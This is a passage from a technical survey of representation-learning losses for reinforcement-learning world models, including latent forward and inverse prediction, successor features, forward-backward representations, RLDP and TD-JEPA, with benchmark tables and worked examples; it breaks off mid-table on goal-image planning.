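
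Latent forward prediction worked well with changing backgrounds but failed with fixed ones, even after Sobal and colleagues searched 100 settings for each method and type of noise. With a fixed background, the encoder can reach zero loss while ignoring the dot. If it copies the values of some background pixels into its features, the forward model can predict them perfectly by returning them unchanged. These features also vary between sequences and, for random noise, are independent of one another, so they satisfy the variance and covariance penalties. A contrastive loss has the same weakness, because a fixed background helps distinguish the true next image from images in other sequences.

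Another test put three dots in each image. Actions moved the first dot, the second moved at random, and the third stayed still within each sequence but changed position between sequences. The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error in a square with sides of length 1.

| Training of the encoder | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, variance-covariance | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
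| Forward, contrastive | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse and forward | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| True positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The features learned with the forward losses mainly encoded the stationary dot, while those learned with the inverse loss encoded only the controlled dot. Reconstruction features encoded both. No method could do well on the random dot, because the probe used predictions made from the first image alone.

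*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a version of Pong where the agent controls both bats. It used more powerful probes, so a high error suggests that the information is missing, not just hard to read out. A probe with an error of 1 does no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
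| Forward, Gaussian regulariser | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| The same, with tuned settings | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse and forward | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |

An agent playing Pong needs features that record both the ball and the bats, but neither loss produced them at its default settings. The untrained encoder recorded the ball better than any trained encoder in the table, so training had removed information about it. Tuning recovered most of this information in Pong but helped much less in two more complex games. One was a golf game in which the player steers a ball around moving obstacles. There, the inverse features recorded the ball almost perfectly but neither type of obstacle, while the features trained with the Gaussian regulariser mostly recorded the wooden background.

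These failures were not visible in the training loss. In the third game, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose to 1.0.

Number of features alone doesn't explain the result. The encoder had 192 features, and the games' positions and other visible quantities needed only six to eight numbers. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, offer an explanation based on sets of features. They prove that an ideal latent forward model without actions selects, among the sets $S$ that the regulariser allows, the one whose current values $Y_t(S)$ say most about their own next values:

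$$\max_S \; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

A fixed or slow pattern predicts itself almost perfectly, down to its finest details, so those details can fill the latent state.

By the same account, an unpredictable feature can survive if it helps to predict others. A traffic light that changes at random is unpredictable, but its colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move, so a forward model that encodes the traffic may also encode the light. In an experiment by Levy and colleagues, a random light indicated which of two pictures would be replaced next, and they varied how reliably it did so. The more reliable the light was, the more accurately a probe could recover it from an encoder with only three features.

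Slow features can be useful and still not give a planner what it needs. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), the agent has to move one ball to a target without hitting another ball that moves on its own. After training with a latent forward loss and the Gaussian regulariser, distances between latent states correlated at 0.40 with differences in the uncontrolled ball's position, but at almost exactly zero with differences in the controlled ball's position. A probe might still recover the controlled ball's position, but a planner that minimises latent distance to the goal would get little guidance from it.

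### Small, still and random objects

Small objects have little influence on a pixel loss because the loss weights everything by area. A 3 × 3 pixel fruit covers 0.2% of a 64 × 64 image, so an encoder can omit it with hardly any increase in the loss. Raffin and colleagues found that autoencoders did not reconstruct objects that were too small, even when the task depended on them.

Latent losses don't weight objects by area, but they provide little signal about objects that rarely move. Suppose a robot chooses among four equally likely actions, and a drawer moves in one transition out of 100. Even if only the drawer revealed the action in those transitions, recording it would reduce the average inverse loss by at most $0.01 \times \ln 4 = 0.014$ nats. Usually the arm's movement already identifies the action, so the gain is zero. The block's orientation in Push-T was poorly recorded for much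 the same reason.

A squared latent forward loss doesn't require the encoder to represent the drawer either, since leaving it out doesn't make the other features harder to predict unless they depend on it. A variance penalty can encourage the encoder to represent the drawer's position, but only if that position varies in the data. If the drawer stays shut in every recording, the encoder can't learn what an open drawer looks like, whatever the loss.

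*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested a feature that was easy to see but impossible to predict. A patch in the corner of the image showed a random bit at each step, and the agent earned a reward if its action matched the bit. The forward theorem excludes this case because the reward depends on the action. A linear probe recovered the bit with 51% accuracy after latent forward prediction and 52% after training with an inverse loss on random actions, against 50% by chance. Increasing the latent state from 16 to 1,024 features raised the forward model's accuracy only to 56%.

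Unpredictability may not have been the only cause of the failure, because a forward model that received the action also left out a bit that the action controlled, which it could in principle have predicted. Predictability did matter in a second environment, where forward features recovered the bit that decided the reward with 100% accuracy when it was constant but only 61% when it was random.

When the behaviour policy's actions usually matched the bit, the inverse features encoded it perfectly, because the bit helped to predict the action.

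### When the goal itself is missing

Raffin and colleagues observed that forward and inverse models usually encode the robot's position but not a target that the robot doesn't move. In their navigation task, the target either stayed in place across episodes or moved between them. For each image, they found the nearest neighbours in latent space and calculated the mean squared distance between its true state and theirs. The true state was the robot's position when the target was fixed, and its position relative to the target when the target moved.

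| Features | Fixed target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Inverse | 0.019 | 0.770 |
| Inverse and forward | 0.016 | 0.747 |
| Autoencoder | 0.017 | 0.721 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.016 | 0.130 |

The robot's position is enough when the target is fixed, because the policy can learn from reward where to go. But when the target moved, images with similar inverse features often showed the robot in quite different positions relative to the target. The plain autoencoder did little better, but the variational autoencoder, which also pushes its latent states towards a chosen distribution, did much better.

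When a robot arm had to press a button that moved between episodes, both autoencoders had an error of 0.0027, close to the 0.0025 with the true state. The inverse features had an error of 0.2705, with or without a forward loss.

Whether information missing from the features matters depends on how the agent receives its goal. If a planner is given a picture of the robot at the target, it needs only the robot's position in that picture and in the current image, but a policy that has to find a button in the current image needs features that include the button.

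### Noise that the agent sets off

Inverse models can ignore independent noise, but not necessarily noise triggered by the agent's own actions. Suppose the "stay" action in the corridor also switches a screen on the wall to a new random picture. Before the screen was added, "left" and "stay" looked the same at the left wall, which accounted for part of the irreducible loss of 0.139 nats. Now a change of picture shows that the robot stayed, so an encoder that records the picture can reduce the loss to zero, although the picture is useless for reaching any tile. The noisy television in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* responded to the agent's actions similarly.

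Longer horizons don't solve this. The theory of multi-step inverse models assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the actions, and here it does. A forward loss pushes the encoder to drop the picture, because the next picture is random and encoding it increases the prediction error. When the two losses are combined, their weights determine whether the encoder keeps the picture.

### What the remedies add

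The forward theorem seems to suggest adding a forward loss to an inverse one, but the form of that loss matters. Forward information is the entropy of the next latent state $Z'$ minus the uncertainty about it that remains once the current latent state $Z$ and the action $A$ are known:

$$J_{\text{fwd}} = H(Z') - H(Z'|Z,A)$$

A squared latent loss reduces only the uncertainty in the second term. It does not train the encoder to increase the first term by recording another predictable object, such as the fruit. The inverse loss trains the encoder to record such an object only if the object helps to identify the action. This helps explain why the encoders trained on both losses still missed the stationary dot, the Pong score and Raffin and colleagues' moving target.

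A contrastive forward loss, like the one in the *catcher* experiments, also favours latent states that differ from one another. It can therefore lead the features to encode the fruit, but it may also fill them with slow distractors.

Reward prediction is more selective. In Pendharkar's experiment, adding reward prediction to latent forward prediction raised probe accuracy for the random bit from 51% to 100%. Labelling 2% of the transitions with rewards gave 77%, and labelling 5% gave 100%. The encoder kept the bits that affected the reward and dropped those that did not, whether or not the agent controlled them. A few reward labels can therefore be enough for a known goal, but this selectivity is a disadvantage if a later goal depends on a discarded bit.

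Reconstruction is the safest of these losses when the goal is unknown and the relevant objects are large enough. It retained every bit in Pendharkar's experiment, including the irrelevant ones, and both predictable dots in Sobal and colleagues' experiment. It also worked with fixed backgrounds unless they were much brighter than the dot. But it uses capacity on everything visible and may still miss a small target.

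Reconstructing part of an image can also help the features capture related objects. When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one picture in a collage, the features then captured a second picture that the first helped to predict. However, pictures unrelated to either became harder to recover from the features, and each result came from a single training run.

Karmann and colleagues predict changes in the image instead of the image itself. Their method subtracts each image from the next, encodes the difference, and trains a small network to predict that code from the two latent states. The subtraction removes a fixed background but keeps moving objects, whether or not the agent controls them. A Gaussian regulariser on the latent states encourages the encoder to also keep static information. With the same settings in all three games, probe error stayed below 0.1 for every quantity,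 including the golf obstacles.

They also tested planning on the four tasks used for LeWorldModel, with a wood texture that changed between episodes but not within them. For goals 25 steps away, average success was 20.4% for LeWorldModel, 77.2% with an inverse loss, 81.8% with difference images and 86.4% with both. This is good evidence that the two losses complement each other when the background is fixed. The tests do not cover moving backgrounds, which the subtraction would not remove.

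### Predicting what separates the agent from its goal

Another approach is to tell the model what the goal is. Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, start from the observation that a planner doesn't need equally accurate predictions for all action sequences. Suppose sequence $i$ has true cost $c_i$ and predicted cost $\hat c_i$, with sequence 1 the best, and the planner chooses the lowest predicted cost. Its choice will be within $\epsilon$ of the best if

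$$|\hat c_1 - c_1| < \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\hat c_i - c_i| < (c_i - c_1) - \epsilon$$

where the second condition applies to every sequence that is more than $\epsilon$ worse than the best. If the best cost is 1 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the prediction for a sequence with a true cost of 10 can be wrong by almost 8.5. For a sequence with a true cost of 2, the error must be less than 0.5. The model should therefore be most accurate on sequences that come close to the goal.

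Goal-aware prediction encodes the current image and the goal image together. A decoder reconstructs the difference between them, and a forward model predicts how the latent state changes with each action. During training, the goal is the last image of a recorded sequence, so training needs no rewards or labels. Anything that looks the same in both images drops out of the difference, including a fixed background or an object that the task leaves alone. The difference also shrinks as the agent approaches the goal, which makes the most important predictions easier.

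Nair and colleagues trained on 100,000 images of a simulated robot arm moving at random over a table with three blocks. They then set four tasks with goal images: pushing one block, pushing two, closing a door and opening it. Of the models tested, the goal-aware model had the highest average prediction error over 1,000 random action sequences but the lowest on the ten best sequences.

It also had the highest success rate on all four tasks, beating a standard latent model with reconstruction and one whose encoder learned from action prediction. The advantage was 10 to 20 percentage points on three tasks. This is more direct evidence of generalisation to new goals than most of the probe results, because the robot had to reach the goals. However, the goals involved the same kinds of scene and movement as the training data.

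The method's model still has to predict moving distractors and changes in lighting, because these also appear in the difference between the current image and the goal. Nair and colleagues expect that an agent would need human guidance to ignore such changes. The goal must also be an image, which rules out instructions such as "avoid the moving obstacles" unless another part of the agent handles them. Because the encoder needs a goal as input, it doesn't provide one fixed description of each state that every later policy could use.

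### When leaving things out is intended

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their inverse loss may discard information that later tasks need, but call this "a feature rather than a bug". They argue that perception should keep the distinctions that matter for the agent's available actions. This makes sense in their planning tests, where the agent has to bring itself or an object to a position shown in the goal image, and nothing that moves independently affects the best route.

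The reply holds for goals where the best action depends only on the controllable state, provided the encoder has recovered that state. A one-step inverse model may fail to recover it, because it can map distant positions to the same features. The reply also holds when the reward depends on uncontrollable things that never change which action is best, as with the lamp penalty in the corridor, although action values may be harder to learn if the features leave out the lamp.

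The features fail when the agent's best action depends on something it can't control. For example, the fruit's position determines where the paddle should go, and the button's position determines where the arm should reach. Golf obstacles and traffic lights also affect what the agent should do.

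## New goals without further training: rewards as linear functions of features

Zero-shot reinforcement learning requires an agent to pursue a new goal without further training. The usual method approximates the new goal's reward as a weighted sum of the features. Features that retain all the information about the state can still fail if no weighted sum of them is close to that reward.

### From features to a policy

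Successor features are the expected discounted sum of future features under a given policy. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe how an agent uses them:

1. The agent trains an encoder $\phi$ on transitions without reward, which gives each state $d$ features.
2. For many weight vectors $w$, it learns a policy $\pi_w$ for the reward $\phi(s)^\top w$, along with that policy's successor features.
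3. When a new reward $r$ arrives, it finds the weights that best fit $r$ on a sample of states.
4. It acts with the policy for those weights.

A single network covers all the weight vectors in step 2, because it takes $w$ as an input. It learns

$$\psi(s,a,w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi_w\right]$$

The same weights apply at every step, so they can come out of the sum, and $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$ is the action value for the reward $\phi(s)^\top w$. The policy takes the action with the highest value:

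$$\pi_w(s) = \arg\max_a \psi(s,a,w)^\top w$$

The network learns $\psi$ much as Q-learning learns action values. The training target is the next state's features plus $\gamma$ times the network's own prediction from that state.

Step 3 is ordinary linear regression, with averages taken over the stored states:

$$w_r = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$$

Borsa and colleagues proved in 2018 that the resulting policy is optimal if $r$ is exactly a weighted sum of the features. The regression then recovers the weights exactly, so $\psi^\top w_r$ gives the policy's true action values for $r$. The policy takes the best action according to its own action values, and any policy with this property is optimal. The proof assumes the network has learned $\psi$ without error.

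Most reward functions don't meet the span condition. 50 features span a 50-dimensional set of rewards, whereas a reward function on 10,000 states has 10,000 free values. For a reward outside the span, the agent optimises the closest weighted sum of the features instead. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that this is the best use of the given features on average if each state's reward is independent of every other state's, but few real goals have rewards like this. If all the later goals are single target states, Ollivier recommends training the agent to reach target states directly.

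### Eight states on a ring

Touati and colleagues give an example where two features are enough for every target state. The states form a ring, and the agent can move one state left or right. With eight states, numbered 0 to 7, the features are

$$\phi(s) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{8},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{8}\right)$$

Suppose the new reward is 1 at state $g$ and 0 elsewhere. If all states are equally common in the data, $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ is half the identity matrix and $\mathbb{E}[\phi\,r]$ is $\phi(g)/8$, so the regression gives $w = \phi(g)/4$. The fitted reward is then $\frac{1}{4}\cos(2\pi(s-g)/8)$, which depends only on the distance from the goal.

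| Steps from the goal | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 |

The fit explains only two sevenths of the reward's variance, so the goal reward is well outside the span of the features and the guarantee doesn't apply. The fitted reward still falls steadily with distance from the goal, so the agent takes the shortest route there and then steps back and forth next to it. This policy is also optimal for the true reward.

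With the goal at state 0, the agent at state 2 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the fitted reward gives action values of 2.11 for moving towards the goal and 1.54 for moving away, compared with true values of 4.74 and 3.84. Both fitted values are too low, but the policy is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the values, which is correct.

The same features fail if the reward is 1 at both state 0 and state 4. These states are opposite each other, so $\phi(4) = -\phi(0)$, their contributions to the regression cancel, and all the weights are zero. The fitted reward then gives the agent no reason to prefer either direction, even though the two features identify its state exactly. Adding the cosine and sine of twice the angle as features solves the problem, because the fitted reward becomes 0.5 at the two goals, 0 at their neighbours and −0.5 at the two states halfway between them.

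### Why coordinates fail in a maze

If the only features in a maze are the coordinates $(x, y)$, a weighted sum $ax + by$ cannot represent the goal of reaching the middle of a room. The sum is a tilted plane, which is highest at an edge of the maze, so an agent that optimises it drives past the goal and stops at a wall. The corridor has the same problem if the only feature is the tile number, measured from the middle. The agent can pursue "go to the right end" or "go to the left end", but for a goal on the middle tile the fitted weight is zero, so every tile gets the same reward.

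The cosine and sine on the ring are also coordinates of eight points around a circle. They work because, for every point on a circle, some linear function of the coordinates is highest there. A non-constant linear function of the coordinates in a room is never highest at a point inside the room.

Features can therefore describe the state fully and still not support new goals with this method. The coordinates distinguish every position, so a policy trained from scratch on the new reward could use them without difficulty. The method fails here because it fits the reward as a linear function of the coordinates.

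### Laplacian features

The cosine and sine belong to a more general family called Laplacian eigenfunctions, or Laplacian features. These are the patterns over states that change least from one step to the next. For a loss weight $\lambda$, their training loss amounts to

$$L_{\text{Lap}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(s_t) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top] - I\big\|_F^2$$

The first term pulls the features of successive states together and would cause collapse on its own. The second term prevents this by requiring each feature to have a mean square of 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others. In a $d$-dimensional grid of any size, one cosine and one sine per dimension are enough to reach any target state.

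Slowly changing features matter here, but latent forward prediction doesn't always select them. For random moves on the eight-state ring, the constant has eigenvalue 1, the cosine and sine have 0.71, and the pattern that alternates between odd and even states has −1. An ideal two-feature encoder trained by policy-averaged latent prediction ranks patterns by their squared eigenvalues, so it would keep the constant and the alternating pattern. These two are useless for reaching a target state because every action switches between odd and even states.

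An agent normally has to train a network to predict successor features, even when it already has Laplacian features. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) describes a way to compute the successor features from the Laplacian eigenvectors instead.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier introduced forward-backward (FB) representations in 2021 to learn the features and successor features together. The name does not refer to forward and inverse dynamics models. FB representations approximate the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of future visits to $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The action value is the sum of these expected visits, each multiplied by the reward of the state visited, so the successor measure contains all the information about the dynamics needed to evaluate $\pi$ under a new reward.

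FB approximates it as the product of two networks:

$$M^{\pi_w}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,w)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the data. For a new reward, the weights are $w_r = \mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$. For a target state $g$ they are simply $B(g)$, up to scale. The agent then takes the action with the largest $F(s,a,w_r)^\top w_r$.

If the approximation is exact, the policy is optimal for every reward. But with continuous states, an exact product needs infinitely many features. Touati and colleagues note that with $d$ features the guarantee covers only rewards in the span of $B$, so FB has the same kind of limit as other successor features. Its advantage is that one criterion selects the features. A constant zero output doesn't satisfy that criterion, so FB needs no separate remedy for complete collapse.

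Predicting visits over a long period also makes the important patterns easier to separate. For random moves on a ring of 100 states, the two slowest non-constant patterns have nearly equal one-step eigenvalues, 0.998 and 0.992. In the sum over all future steps, with a discount close to 1, the corresponding values are about 507 and 127, so a method with limited capacity can identify which pattern to keep.

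Neither approach covers objectives that can't be expressed as a reward function. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives exploration as an example and notes that FB policies are deterministic in practice.

### A test of eleven methods

Touati and colleagues compared FB with successor features built on ten different encoders. Six of these were an inverse model, a forward model that predicts the next state, a latent forward model with a slowly updated target network, an autoencoder, Laplacian features and an untrained random network. The other four used contrastive learning, a diversity criterion called APS, and two low-rank approximations of the dynamics. The paper labels the inverse model ICM, but its loss contains only action prediction.

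The 13 tasks were in four simulated environments. One task was Maze, which has 20 target positions in four rooms. The other 12 were movements such as standing, running and jumping, with four tasks each for a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. The inputs were positions and velocities, not images. The methods learned from three stored datasets, collected by the exploration algorithms RND, APS and Proto, except that APS, which was also one of the methods, could learn only from its own dataset. Touati and colleagues repeated every setting with ten random seeds. At test time, the agents received rewards for 10,000 states or, in Maze, the target position.

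The table averages the published returns over tasks and datasets. The highest possible return is about 1,000.

| Features | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 16 | 225 | 311 | 534 |
| Inverse model | 6 | 579 | 563 | 164 |
| Next-state prediction | 10 | 589 | 447 | 529 |
| Latent forward prediction | 11 | 404 | 188 | 448 |
| Laplacian | 570 | 594 | 419 | 449 |
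| Forward-backward | 482 | 640 | 533 | 506 |

Touati and colleagues also expressed each score as a percentage of what TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, achieved on the same data with the true rewards. The only two methods that did consistently well were FB, which averaged 81%, and Laplacian features, which averaged 74%.

Inverse and next-state features performed well on Walker and Cheetah, and inverse features beat FB on Cheetah. The form of the rewards probably explains this. Cheetah's reward grows in proportion to forward speed up to a target speed, so a feature that records speed is nearly the reward itself. Walker's rewards depend on posture and speed. In Maze, where the reward is a spike at one position, all three forward and inverse methods scored no better than a random network.

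Touati and colleagues attribute the Maze result to the coordinates problem. Position already describes the maze well, so an encoder can achieve a low prediction loss without learning anything else. A two-dimensional plot of the next-state features resembled a map of the maze. The explanation is only approximate because the networks scaled every feature vector to the same length, so the features were not exactly linear in $x$ and $y$.

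Forward and inverse prediction also failed in ways this argument does not explain. Latent forward prediction was poor on Cheetah, and on Walker's walking task it scored 857 and 791 on two of the datasets but 30 on the third. Inverse features failed on Quadruped, where random features had the highest average in the table, so a good score there is weak evidence that training improved the features.

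The comparison used one set of hyperparameters for nearly everything, chosen by hand on Walker with the RND dataset. That avoids tuning to each task, but some methods might have done better with other settings.

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for the ranking. It derives a single set of features that is best for three kinds of later task: reaching a random target state, random dense rewards, and a few rewards scattered at random. Among the methods in the comparison, Laplacian and FB features come closest to this set, though neither matches it exactly. The proof assumes that policies stay near a reference policy, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning the ideal features.

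### Latent prediction with orthogonal features

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* that latent forward prediction scored poorly on zero-shot control because its features partially collapsed. They trained a latent forward model with a slowly updated target and measured the cosine similarity between the features of randomly chosen states. The similarity rose during training, although the encoder never collapsed completely. As the features become more alike, their weighted sums cover fewer rewards.

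Their method, regularised latent dynamics prediction (RLDP), adds the same orthogonality term as the Laplacian loss:

$$L_{\text{RLDP}} = L_{\text{dyn}} + \lambda\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top] - I\big\|_F^2$$

Here $L_{\text{dyn}}$ is the squared error of the latent forward model, which predicts one or five steps ahead given the recorded actions. RLDP therefore favours features whose changes are predictable given the action, whereas the Laplacian loss favours those that change little from one state to the next. RLDP also scales all latent states to the same length. After training, the encoder stays fixed while the agent learns successor features and policies on top of it.

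A weight as small as $\lambda = 0.01$ stopped the rise in similarity, and $\lambda = 1$ gave the best returns. The next table shows average returns over four tasks per environment. Every method used the RND dataset and 512 features. PSM learns features from the future visits of a fixed collection of policies. Pointmass is a maze with a target in each corner.

| Features | Cheetah | Quadruped | Pointmass |
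|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 128 | 171 | 183 |
| Forward-backward | 377 | 554 | 610 |
| PSM | 434 | 546 | 629 |
| RLDP | 436 | 613 | 671 |

RLDP roughly matched the more complicated methods, though there were only four seeds and results varied widely between them. On Walker, PSM did better on all four tasks, scoring 451 against RLDP's 334 on running. The Pointmass score contrasts sharply with the failure of latent prediction in Maze, but the set-ups differ. Random features also did better on Pointmass than in Maze, so the regulariser may not explain the whole difference.

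RLDP had a clearer advantage on narrow data. Jajoo and colleagues compared methods on six datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, collected by partly trained or expert agents. RLDP had the highest average return over ten seeds on five of the six. HILP, which learns features whose distances reflect the number of steps between states, scored higher on the sixth (52 against 45), but the difference was not significant. Each test used the benchmark's usual reward for that dataset, so these results measure robustness to narrow data more than transfer to new goals.

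An experiment on three of these datasets separates the parts of the loss. A score of 100 is roughly expert level, and each score is an average over four seeds. "Future visits" refers to the main FB loss.

| Encoder loss | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality only | 51 | 56 | 95 |
| Latent prediction only | 49 | 55 | 98 |
| Future visits only | 64 | 59 | 89 |
| Future visits and orthogonality (FB) | 55 | 50 | 37 |
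| Latent prediction and orthogonality (RLDP) | 89 | 76 | 101 |
| All three | 89 | 49 | 27 |

RLDP did well on HalfCheetah and Hopper only when its two parts were used together. Adding the future-visits loss made the results much worse on Hopper and Walker2D. Jajoo and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss evaluates actions chosen by the policies being learned, whereas latent prediction uses only recorded actions. If the data don't contain the policies' actions, the network has to extrapolate their consequences, and its errors affect the encoder.

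Jajoo and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. If the reward lies in the span of the features, the agent always takes the action with the highest learned value, and some further assumptions hold, the shortfall in return is at most

$$\frac{D\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{L_{\text{RLDP}}}{1-\sqrt{L_{\text{RLDP}}/\lambda}}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $L_{\text{RLDP}}$ must be less than $\lambda$, and $D$ measures how differently the two policies use the state-action pairs in the data. The bound requires both policies to stay within the data. It is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\lambda = 1$, $D = 1$ and a loss of 0.01, it allows a shortfall of about 264 times $R_{\max}$, although no policy can earn more than 50 times $R_{\max}$.

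The hardest test was a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions and 45 tasks. Jajoo and colleagues trained the encoders on stored data, froze them, and then trained the policies through interaction with the simulator. RLDP was competitive with FB, PSM and HILP overall, but its scores were uneven across tasks. It scored 5 on crouching, compared with 93 for PSM, and 40 on standing with both arms low, where the other three scored over 250. On many tasks, such as crawling and rotating, all four scored far below an agent that learned its features and policies together online.

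### Predicting the long run under many policies

RLDP predicts individual future states, while successor features depend on long-run sums. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) changes the latent prediction loss so that the predictor learns those sums directly. It uses a state encoder $\phi$, which supplies the input to the policy and the predictor, and a task encoder $b$, which supplies the features for fitting a reward. For a robot in a building, the state encoder might record joint angles and the task encoder might record which room the robot is in.

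The predictor $\psi$ estimates the discounted sum of future task features under policy $\pi_w$. Its loss is

$$L = \big\|\psi(\phi(s_t),a_t,w) - \mathrm{sg}\big(b(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\psi(\phi(s_{t+1}),a',w)\big)\big\|^2$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_w$ would take in the next state. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name. The target combines one recorded step with the network's own prediction from there, so the agent needs no recordings of each policy. The predictor's output is the successor features, and the error also trains $\phi$. A second loss, with the encoders' roles exchanged, trains $b$, and an orthogonality term keeps the features of both encoders diverse.

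Bagatella and colleagues extend Tang and colleagues' proof to show that an idealised version cannot collapse if its predictors are always optimal. They also show that, when transitions are symmetric and all states are equally common, the encoders' updates match those of a method that approximates the successor measure directly.

They tested eight methods on 65 tasks, each with physical measurements and, separately, with images as input. DMC contains tasks like those of Touati and colleagues, with scores out of 1,000. OGBench contains navigation and object-moving tasks with target states, scored by percentage success rate. The one-step and behaviour-policy rows show results for versions of an earlier latent prediction method, adapted for this comparison.

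| Method | DMC, measurements | DMC, images | OGBench, measurements | OGBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Forward-backward | 648 | 456 | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38.0 | 32.6 |
| RLDP | 610 | 526 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| One-step latent prediction | 619 | 514 | 26.4 | 40.3 |
| Long-run, behaviour policy | 645 | 582 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0 | 41.3 |

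TD-JEPA's clearest win was on DMC with images, where it beat FB by 173 points. With measurements as input, its lead over FB on DMC was small, and FB was slightly ahead on OGBench. In one ant maze with exploratory data, FB succeeded in 52% of trials and TD-JEPA in 20%. On moving a single cube, HILP reached 74% and the long-run behaviour-policy version 79%, compared with 34% for TD-JEPA. With image input, every method succeeded in fewer than 4% of trials on moving two cubes and on a button puzzle.

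The results also qualify earlier rankings. Laplacian features, which ranked second in Touati and colleagues' comparison, came last in all four columns. RLDP scored lower than FB with measurements on both benchmarks but clearly higher on DMC with images. Implementation also matters. Bagatella and colleagues gave every method a separate state encoder and tuned each one, and on the image tasks common to both studies, RLDP scored 2.4 times as much as Jajoo and colleagues had reported.

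### Telling the causes of failure apart

A zero-shot score may be low because the data never visits the region of the goal, even if the features are good. If none of the labelled states earns a reward, the regression sets all the weights to zero, whatever the encoder learned. Training an ordinary agent on the same data with the true reward helps to check whether the data is the problem. On Quadruped with the Proto dataset, TD3 also did poorly, so the low scores there are weak evidence against any encoder. A failure shared by all the encoders also suggests a problem with the data or the policy learning. In Pointmass, all the methods did badly on the bottom-right corner, where RLDP scored 193, compared with at least 795 on each of the other three corners.

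How well a loss works can also depend on the dataset. In Maze, contrastive features scored 736 with the RND dataset but only 12 and 19 with the other two. Laplacian features scored over 430 with all three, so each dataset must have contained enough information to reach many of the goals.

Touati and colleagues measured partial collapse by counting the independent directions in which the features had more than a tiny variance. In Maze, next-state features used 15% of the available directions, inverse and latent forward features used about a third, and Laplacian and FB features used all of them. But extra directions don't help if they hold irrelevant details. Next-state features also used only 15% on Quadruped, where they did very well, and latent forward features used every direction on Walker with the same dataset that gave the score of 30.

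One can test whether the reward lies outside the span by measuring how well the features fit it. A perfect fit rules out this cause, but a poor fit can still give the right policy, as in the ring. The average error in the equation that defines the action values can't replace this test, because Ollivier proves that, under the assumptions of his theory, this error depends only on the number of independent features, not on which ones they are.

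The last three rows of the TD-JEPA comparison help isolate a separate problem, the one-step horizon. Extending latent prediction from one step to the long run under the behaviour policy raised the average score in all four columns, by 68 points on DMC with images. Predicting the long run under the agent's own policies added another 46 points there and 7.6 percentage points on OGBench with measurements, but nothing on OGBench with images. But a longer horizon isn't enough by itself. When Jajoo and colleagues varied RLDP's horizon from 1 to 20 steps, the average return hardly changed, perhaps because RLDP still predicted separate states along recorded paths instead of the long-run sums that determine action values.

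## New goals through planning or a newly trained policy

Fitting a new reward as a weighted sum of features fails when no such sum ranks the states usefully, as when the features are coordinates in a maze. An agent can avoid relying on a weighted sum by planning with its forward model or by training a new policy on its features. Planning needs no further training but relies on distances between latent states. A new policy can use the features in any way a network can learn, but it needs new rewards or demonstrations.

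### Planning towards a goal image

As in LeWorldModel, a planner given a goal image searches for the action sequence whose predicted final latent state $\hat z_H$ is closest to the goal's latent state $z_g$, and replans during execution.

If the agent can reach the goal within the horizon of $H$ steps, the latent distance only has to be smallest at the goal. If the goal is farther away, no candidate sequence reaches it, so the planner makes reliable progress only if states that are fewer steps from the goal are also closer to it in latent space.

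Suppose a robot is at one end of a U-shaped corridor of seven tiles, and the goal is at the other end. The encoder outputs the two coordinates of the robot's tile on the floor plan. Because these coordinates identify the tile, the encoder has zero forward loss and the lowest possible inverse loss.

| Steps to the goal | Latent distance to the goal |
|---|---|
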